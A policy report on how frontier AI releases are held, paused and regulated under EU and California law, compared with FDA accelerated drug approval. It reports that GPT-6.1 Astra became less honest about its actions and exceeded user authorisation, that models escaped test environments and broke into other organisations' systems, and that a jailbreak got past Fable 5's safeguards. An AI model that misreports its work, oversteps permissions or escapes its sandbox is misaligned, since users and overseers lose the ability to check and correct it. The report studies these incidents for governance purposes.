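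OpenAI openly objected to the arrangement when it announced the preview, writing that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The concern about defenders is serious, because hospitals and small companies also have systems to protect and are unlikely to be on a short list of trusted partners. Officials who approve customers one by one also decide which companies get a useful product before their competitors. That may be tolerable for two weeks, as in this case, but if it lasted for months, the government would need a published standard for who qualifies and a way for others to apply.

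### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that got worse

In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model had become less honest about its own actions and worse at staying within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

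A persistent agent that meets an obstacle tries another way, which is useful when the obstacle is a software bug and dangerous when it is a permission the user withheld. The danger is greater if the agent is also dishonest, because a user who leaves it to work for several hours cannot check every step and relies on its account of what it did. If that account is false, the user may not discover an unauthorised action in time to undo it.

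Holding the model back was more sensible than releasing it in stages or with restrictions. Checking customers keeps out people who want to misuse a model, but a well-intentioned hospital or bank would still have received an agent that exceeded its instructions. Filters against dangerous requests would not have helped much either, because the original request could be harmless. OpenAI could have limited what the agent could access, but that would have removed much of the benefit of a more persistent model.

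OpenAI also had an easier question to answer than Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. It could give the old and new versions the same tests and see that the new one did worse, without having to prove that the model could cause a catastrophe or estimate how likely one was. Doing no worse than the old version is a useful minimum requirement for any update, but it works only if the old version was acceptable. Otherwise, a developer could keep selling an unsafe model as long as no update made it worse.

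Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press on September 28, described the decision as a delay. Whether it was a delay or a cancellation matters to anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to it. After a delay, OpenAI might release the same model with better safeguards, and people would want to know what had changed. After a cancellation, it could apply what it learned to a different model, which would then need its own assessment. OpenAI's existing customers lost nothing they already had in either case.

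### Anthropic pauses its own releases

In November, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models for about six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. It also limited internal use of one model.

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it did not know whether the model was dangerous, but it had suitable classifiers ready. In November it knew of the danger but lacked suitable safeguards, so a precautionary rule of adding safeguards could not help. Anthropic could have released the models with filters so broad that they blocked much ordinary work, or offered them only to selected customers. Pausing general release was the simplest way to keep the weakness from reaching many people.

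The decision is notable because Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that a careful company that stops alone lets its least careful competitors set the pace. The six-week pause was too short to test that argument properly. It was about as long as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so it set Anthropic back by roughly one release, and customers could keep using the models they had.

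The limit on internal use addresses the kind of danger Model 2 illustrated, that a model might corrupt the company's code or training data. Misuse classifiers do little to prevent this. A company that pauses only public release may even come to rely more on the model internally, while outsiders cannot examine it.

Customers can plan around a pause more easily if they know roughly how long it will last. But the safety of the next release depends on whether the classifiers have improved, and six weeks may be too little or more than enough time for that. It would be better for the developer to publish the result the classifiers must reach and treat the date as a forecast.

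### Who should make the decision

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's November pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The US government; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all users | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Evidence | A jailbreak reported by Amazon, and government evaluation | A preview of the models' abilities, and concern about cyberattacks | OpenAI's tests of honesty and unauthorised actions | Anthropic's judgment that its classifiers were inadequate |
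| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release | Before release | Before general release |
| How easily reversed | Back after 19 days, with a new classifier | Open to all after 13 days | OpenAI could release a corrected model | Planned to last about six weeks |
| Main cost | Sudden loss of service; more false alarms afterwards | Unequal access for 13 days | Lost work and sales | Delayed sales and access |

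The three decisions made before release disrupted customers much less, because nobody had yet built a business process on the model. That is a strong reason to finish as much testing as possible before release. But a power to suspend a model later is still necessary, because testing can miss problems. Government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found something new within days.

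All four steps were reversible because the companies kept the weights on their own servers. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours and on again when the dispute ended, but it could not undo what users had done with the model in its first three days. With an open-weight model, a company could have made only the decisions that came before release.

To their credit, the two companies acted on their own evidence in September and November, and both gave up sales to do so. Outside experts nevertheless argued that a company should not make such choices alone. The developer designs the tests, decides what result is good enough and earns money when it resumes. The public hears about the releases that a company holds back, but has no comparable list of those that went ahead despite similar concerns from staff.

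The Fable 5 order shows that moving the decision to a government is not enough either. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon, which made it harder to trust that the government was judging only the model, so even a well-founded order would have looked suspicious.

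Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed legislation for this. But the company objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein, who is outside the company, similarly argued that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to give it meaningful standards and a defined procedure.

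## European and Californian law: when the assessment must be ready

The European Union and California both set legal deadlines for risk assessments. In the EU, a developer is supposed to finish the assessment and judge the risks acceptable before it sells a model. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment by the day of release, but it largely decides what the assessment includes. Neither law requires a company to get government permission before releasing a model.

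### The EU: assess first, then sell

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025.

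The steps and deadlines are in a separate Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The part on dangerous capabilities, reproduced in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes a four-step assessment in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

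A developer that follows the Code completes this process at least once before placing the model on the EU market, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, safeguards that attackers may get around, and improvements in the model after the assessment. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.

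The Code also gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing time for most risks and test methods. That is four weeks, or 28 of the 39 days between Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Independent evaluators must normally also test the model before release. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may still release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those METR's reviewers accepted in October 2026, when Anthropic could veto their review. They would also have helped the outside testing team that critics of GPT-5.4 Pro proposed.

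### The Model Report and its three-week extension

The developer describes all this in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains only two of the full report's five main parts.

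| Part of the Model Report | Main contents | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Abilities, versions, expected uses (including in AI development), intended behaviour | Up to 15 business days late |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that judgment, how the company made the decision | Due without delay |
| Assessment and safeguards | All relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, risk estimates, safeguards and their limits | Up to 15 business days late |
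| Outside reports | Available reports from independent evaluators, or the reason there are none | Up to 15 business days late |
| Wider changes in risk | For example, new training techniques that make powerful models cheaper | Due without delay |

The extension gives the developer more time to write up its assessment but not for testing, because the interim report must already contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the assessment behind that argument must be finished. However, the AI Office may receive the argument three weeks before the test results that support it. The required contents also do not explicitly include the date of each test, so the AI Office might not notice that a developer had finished its tests during the extension unless it asked for more records. Missing dates caused the same uncertainty about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

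Fifteen business days is a short extension by the standards of 2025. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro one day later than that, and its dangerous-capability results up to 24 days later. The Code did not exist then, and its deadline is for a report to the regulator, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

The public may get much less information than the AI Office. Developers have to publish a summarised Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no deadline for this summary, so a company could comply fully without showing customers anything about its safety tests by the day of release.

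### Updates after release

A developer must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that its argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. Possible reasons include a serious incident, a near miss, a better test method or a material change in what the model can do. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then five business days to give the AI Office access to it. If the update is needed because the developer deliberately changed the model, the developer must finish the update and the underlying assessment before selling the changed version.

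The Code's examples of a material change include additional computing power when the model answers questions, which is what separated GPT-5.4 Pro from the ordinary version. Even though both versions use the same underlying model, a developer following the Code would have to consider whether the extra computing undermined its earlier argument. If it did, the developer would have to reassess the model before releasing the Pro version, although it could reuse any results that still applied.

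Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similar to one they have already assessed. A company that releases a stronger model every six weeks may rarely have to make the six-month update, because each model soon stops being among its most capable. Customers may still be using the older model, so the developer's duty to watch for new evidence matters more than the six-month deadline.

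### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The Code allows a form of inherited assessment, in which a developer carries over a conclusion about one model to another and examines only the differences. The new model must be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. That requires three things:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
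- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for the exemption on a given risk does not need independent evaluators for that risk, either before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, it also does not need six-month updates. The developer still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks, so it cannot claim the exemption just by describing a release as minor.

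Anthropic relied on a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5 when it assessed Claude Opus 5. If the earlier conclusion turns out to be wrong and the reference model loses its status, the Code gives the developer six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. A developer could release several new models in that time. The duty to update a report when its argument fails may require action sooner, but it has no fixed deadline.

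Some reference models may never have had a full assessment under the Code. Normally a reference model must have completed one, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, but any model already on the market when the Code appeared can also qualify. Claude Opus 4 is one of these, although Anthropic never publicly settled whether it had crossed the biological-weapons threshold. A developer could not use it as a reference model if there were other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception for older models matters less each year, since new frontier models easily outscore those of 2025, but it could still help a company that releases a smaller model.

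### What the Commission can enforce

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalise anyone under these rules. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, and seek recalls. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes the procedure, in which independent experts can be appointed to evaluate a model and developers have the right to answer preliminary findings. People who work for AI companies can report violations through a secure channel.

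The AI Office has to do this with a small staff. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 people. With so few specialists, the AI Office will find it hard to check long technical reports from several companies before their next models arrive.

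On August 24 the AI Office used its power to demand information from general-purpose AI (GPAI) companies for the first time, and it put additional questions to those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The best-known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models escaped test environments in the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on October 14 that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

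By December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January.

The Commission may have difficulty showing that the AI Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption covers such incidents, the EU will have little control over the period between a model's first internal use and its release, when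 developers do much of their riskiest testing.

The Code calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, including before release, but ties the Model Report's deadline to the date of sale. A model that a company never sells, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would therefore have no deadline for its own report.

### California: publish what you promised

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its safety duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the legal database AGORA, requires these developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills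 or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report. The duty also applies to a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer's framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI could therefore still argue that a product like GPT-5.4 Pro needs no report of its own.

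Whether a model is called a "preview" matters less under California law than it did to Google. A release counts if the developer makes the model available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview open to the general public would almost certainly count, but a small trial with hired testers would not.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The EU Code has no such regular channel for information about unreleased models. A developer in Anthropic's position might have had to report the risks from Model 2 to the state, even if it published nothing.

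California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a required report, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. At 3% of annual sales, the European maximum would be about $15 million for a company with just over $500 million in sales, and more for a larger company.

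The law also lacks routine inspections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised it for having no systematic way to verify compliance, so that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

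### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it the company promised to assess each new model in the four risk categories that the EU Code also names and to assign a tier from one to three in each, with different safeguards for different tiers. In September the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this promise. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in any category in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

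Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, but SB 53 could apply either way. If OpenAI never assigned them, it did not follow its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it seems to have left results out of a transparency report that should have summarised them. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

OpenAI maintains that it complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the new document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. Its system cards gave ratings under the older framework, including the highest level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity. OpenAI can therefore argue that it assessed the risks of cyberattacks and weapons and reported the results on another scale.

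That defence is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after the card appeared, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. This evidence is useful, but without a risk tier for loss of control, nobody outside the company can tell which of the promised safeguards should apply. The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control, although a court might read the framework differently.

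A dispute over an earlier model shows how much can depend on a company's wording. The Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading and had tried to clarify the wording, which it admitted was "ambiguous", in the safety report it released with the model. A commitment does not constrain a company very strictly if the company can explain what it meant when the time comes to comply.

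The law may also give companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out to Fortune that companies are free to pick their own rules. A company that promises detailed ratings can break the law by omitting one, while a vaguer framework is harder to violate. The state could reduce this incentive by setting minimum requirements for what the assessments contain.

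According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project argues that SpaceXAI, which released Grok 4.5 in July, may have broken the law by failing to publish transparency documents. The Midas Project can publicise such cases but cannot take them to court under SB 53.

### Early evidence, and New York's version

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues examine how California should put SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They call this a "critical first step" and argue that others should follow.

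The paper recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first recommendation partly agrees with ARI's criticism, since "trust but verify" requires someone able to verify. The second matters because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or injury, so a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. In the EU, a developer that follows the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

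The study is mainly a guide to choices California still has to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the answers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. That does not discredit their advice, but independent figures on compliance would be more useful. From January 1, 2027, the Office is due to publish anonymised reports on incidents.

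SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as the Carnegie study notes. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 also relies on published safety frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

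### One model, released on a Monday

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code releases its most capable model in the EU and California on a Monday. Its automated biology tests are finished, but a trial of how much the model helps novices plan a biological attack will run for another four months.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| That Monday | A finished assessment that finds the risks acceptable, and at least an interim report to the AI Office | A published summary of the assessments made under the developer's framework, with their results |
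| Three weeks later | The full Model Report, with test results | Nothing further about the release |
| Six months later | An updated report, unless an exception applies | By then, two confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, on the default schedule |

Under the Code, the unfinished trial does not automatically stop the release. Trials with people are one of several test methods in the Code, and the developer may have enough other evidence. The developer could also assume that the model is dangerous and show that its safeguards are strong enough, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But if the case that the risk is acceptable depends on the trial's result, the developer has to wait for that result. It cannot release the model first and use the 15 business days afterward to find out.

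In California, the answer depends on the developer's framework. If the developer promised there to finish such trials before release, it breaks the law by releasing the model on Monday. If the framework allows the trials to finish later, the developer can release the model and summarise the tests it has completed, but must not imply that the trial is over. SB 53 itself does not require the developer to find the model safe, so an honest summary of worrying results would meet the publication duty, although the framework might still forbid the release.

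The EU Code requires a finding of acceptable risk, but the developer makes that finding itself. The AI Office receives the report and does not have to approve it before the model goes on sale. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to act when people are already using the model.

The two laws differ most if the trial ends badly. Under the Code, the developer would have to update its report within a reasonable time and restrict or withdraw the model if its safeguards no longer kept the risk acceptable. SB 53 imposes no general duty to correct a transparency report when a later test changes what is known about the risk. The developer would have to act on the result if its framework required it, and it could not keep making misleading statements about the risk. Otherwise, it could wait to publish the result until it released its next frontier model, or omit the result if it was not part of that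 model's assessment.

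## Accelerated approval of medicines: sale first, confirmation later

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some medicines before showing that patients who take them live longer or feel better. Under this conditional approval, the company must run another trial to find out, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails. The FDA therefore has long experience deciding what to do when an important result arrives after people have started using a product, a problem that is new in AI.

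### Approval on a substitute measure

Accelerated approval was a response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when long trials were delaying treatments for people with a fatal disease. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and meets an unmet need, usually because few other treatments exist. The FDA then accepts evidence about a surrogate endpoint, something doctors can measure early that should predict how patients will eventually fare. For cancer drugs, this is often tumour shrinkage.

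Some surrogates have strong evidence behind them. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of lowering LDL cholesterol, which the FDA accepts as a sign of lower cardiovascular risk even for ordinary approval. For accelerated approval, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Avastin at first seemed to delay the growth of advanced breast cancer, but four later trials did not show that patients lived longer, partly because the treatment caused deaths. To catch such cases, the FDA requires a confirmatory trial, which normally measures how patients feel, function or survive.

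The lung cancer drug Zepzelca shows how accelerated approval is supposed to end when a drug fails its confirmatory trial. The FDA approved it in June 2020 because it shrank tumours in people whose cancer had returned after chemotherapy. In the confirmatory trial of 724 people, those who took Zepzelca alone lived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy, as Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. The manufacturer announced the result on June 12, 2026 and agreed to give up the approval. The FDA withdrew it 110 days later, after patients had been taking the drug for this purpose for six years.

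### Makena: four years from failure to removal

Makena took much longer to remove because its manufacturer objected. The FDA approved this hormone injection on February 3, 2011 for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. The evidence came from a trial of 463 women. According to *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, 36.3% of the women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of the others. The researchers had not designed the trial to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required another trial to find out.

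| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2019 | The manufacturer completed the confirmatory trial | 97 months |
| March 2019 to October 2020 | The FDA considered the failed trial and proposed withdrawal | 19 months |
| October 2020 to August 2021 | The manufacturer asked for a hearing and the FDA decided to grant one | 10 months |
| August 2021 to October 2022 | Both sides prepared for the hearing | 14 months |
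| October 2022 to April 2023 | The FDA held the hearing and made its final decision | 6 months |

The confirmatory trial was already under way when the FDA approved Makena, as Pharmaceutical Processing World reported at the time. But once the drug was on sale and doctors treated it as standard care, American women had little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. The company recruited mostly abroad. Only 22% of participants came from the United States, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine.

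On March 8, 2019, the manufacturer announced that the trial had failed. Among 1,708 women, the rate of premature birth was 11% with Makena and 11.5% with the placebo. Among their babies, 5.6% in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group died or had serious health problems. The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA that October to withdraw the drug, and an FDA advisory committee discussed it three weeks later. The agency did not formally propose withdrawal until October 5, 2020.

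The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days after that and got extra time to submit its evidence. It could keep selling the drug in the meantime. Covis Pharma then took over the drug and continued the case. The FDA's acting commissioner withdrew from the decision because she had worked on Makena before, so the chief scientist took her place and granted the hearing in August 2021. Witten (2023) describes the following year of preparation in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*. The two sides argued over documents, and she consulted them about which experts should sit on the committee.

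The hearing lasted three days. Covis agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, but argued that the women in it had been at lower risk than those in the original trial. It wanted to keep Makena on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another study. To support this, it had searched the failed trial for women who seemed to benefit and found a group of 87. Dividing 1,708 people in enough ways will probably produce a small group that did well by chance, and Witten considered the analysis a reason for further research at most.

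Selling the drug early slowed the trial by discouraging American women from joining. It also gave Covis an argument against the result, because the women who did join differed from the drug's American users.

The committee voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit and 14–1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new study. Several members said nobody had proved the drug useless, but they still voted to remove it because the company had to show that it worked and the drug had known risks such as blood clots. The patient representative said that if Makena stayed on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial.

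Witten reported in January 2023, both sides submitted final arguments in March, and the FDA withdrew Makena and its generic versions on April 6. Fortune (2023) called this the first time the agency had formally forced off the market a drug approved on promising early data. The FDA had overruled Avastin's manufacturer in 2011, but only over the drug's use against breast cancer.

Covis said that use of Makena had fallen by 45% since the failed trial was published. Many doctors evidently did not wait for the FDA to act, but more than half of the use continued. Two leading American medical societies changed their advice only after the withdrawal order, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*.

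### How often the promise is kept

Makena was an extreme case. In a broader study, published in JAMA in April 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined the 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA gave to cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years of follow-up, the FDA had converted 63% of them (29) to regular approval, but only 43% (20) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials (AACR, 2024). The FDA therefore converted at least nine approvals without confirmatory trials showing a benefit.

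Conversion to regular approval does not always confirm that a drug helps patients, because the FDA sometimes accepts surrogate measures again. AJMC describes a different study in which 10 of 19 conversions relied on surrogate measures, including seven that used the same measure as the original approval. When the measure is the same, the confirmatory trial repeats the earlier evidence, perhaps more rigorously, without testing whether patients are better off.

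Newer counts cover more drugs but record only the FDA's decisions. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* follows 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to full approval, withdrawn 18% and not yet decided on 20%. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal, though a quarter of the withdrawals took nearly eight years or more. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* gives similar figures for all diseases from 1992 to 2025, with 60% of approvals verified, 14% withdrawn and 26% with trials still running.

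*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, had early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval by the end of 2020. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that later won full approval, and 17% for a use that the FDA later withdrew. In 2020 alone, the share who took a drug for a later withdrawn use was 26%. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite another estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, which patients would have lost if the FDA had waited for complete evidence.

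Companies often finish the required trials late. In 2022, the inspector general responsible for the FDA found that, of 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were past their original completion dates or behind schedule. A study reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that companies missed the agreed deadline for more than half of the trials.

The FDA also orders studies after ordinary approvals and has had similar trouble with them. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were limited. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that by autumn 2025 the manufacturer had enrolled 21 of the 300 patients planned for a safety study. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably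 linked to the drug, one of the risks the study was meant to examine. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the approval.

A company can avoid a confirmatory trial if the FDA gives its drug regular approval on surrogate evidence. Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults from 2006 to 2025 and found that most surrogate-based approvals in recent years were regular approvals. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports their warning that this removes a "safety net" for patients. A conditional scheme protects people only if products with incomplete evidence have to go through it.

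### The reforms of December 2022

Congress changed the scheme in a law enacted on December 29, 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must report on the trial every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw drugs through a faster procedure. The changes did not apply to the withdrawal of Makena, because Congress exempted cases that had already begun.

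According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA considers a trial under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and can show progress. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect* reports that ten of the eleven new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory studies running or completed at the time. For cancer drugs, FDA figures in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* show that conversion to full approval took an average of three years if the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 4.9 years if it started later. Some of that difference may arise because companies start early when a trial is easy to run.

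The requirement has exceptions. In September 2025 the FDA approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, and allowed the company to begin enrolling for its confirmatory trial in early 2026. The requirement also would not have solved Makena's problem, because Makena's trial was already running in 2011. Recruiting most of the participants before the drug went on sale would have helped more.

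The FDA acted faster in the one contested withdrawal since Congress changed the law. It removed Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, seven months after proposing to do so, compared with 11 months for Avastin's breast cancer use and 30 for Makena. But the agency had already started to act more firmly before the change. It withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer from 1999 to 2021 and has withdrawn at least 25 since. The average time to withdrawal also fell, from 9.5 years before 2014 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. Part of that drop may be due to the shorter period covered, because a drug approved in 2020 could not have spent nine years on the market by 2024.

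### Permissions that expire

An American accelerated approval continues until the FDA or the company ends it. The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply for each renewal. PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* explains that the company must submit the application, with an interim report on the unfinished studies, at least six months before the authorisation expires. Regulators specify these studies and their deadlines in the authorisation and publish them, so doctors and patients can see what evidence is missing and when to expect it.

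The European system also requires an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having the medicine immediately must outweigh the risk of incomplete data. Its main advantage is that someone has to decide each year whether to renew the permission. If Makena had held a one-year permission with the same start date, it would have come up for renewal in February 2020, eleven months after the trial failed. A refusal then would have removed the drug more than three years before it was actually removed.

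Annual renewal does not guarantee that companies meet the original conditions. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) finds that, of 69 obligations attached to 26 medicines between 2006 and 2016, 39% changed after authorisation. Some changes may have been sensible corrections to a study, but companies are under little pressure to meet a deadline if the regulator keeps moving it.

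Emergency use authorisation is looser than accelerated approval. During a declared emergency, the FDA can allow an unapproved product if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The authorisation ends with the emergency declaration that supports it, and the agency can revoke it sooner. The FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation that June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The end of an emergency is an uncertain deadline, however. Some COVID-19 authorisations outlasted the US public health emergency, which ended in May 2023, because they depended on a separate declaration.

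### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unmet need is a weak argument for operating most frontier models before their risk assessments are finished. A patient with a fatal cancer may have no other treatment, but someone who wants a frontier model can nearly always use the previous one, as Claude Fable 5's customers could while it was suspended. Competition with other developers is not a comparable need, because it never ends and every company could cite it for every release.

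The case for early access is stronger for people who defend computer systems, because they may need a model's abilities before attackers get them. The government restored Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations before Fable 5 returned. Medicines offer a useful precedent because the FDA approves them for a stated purpose. Zepzelca, for example, lost its approval for one group of patients and kept it for another. An urgent need among defenders could likewise justify giving them the model early without justifying its sale to everyone.

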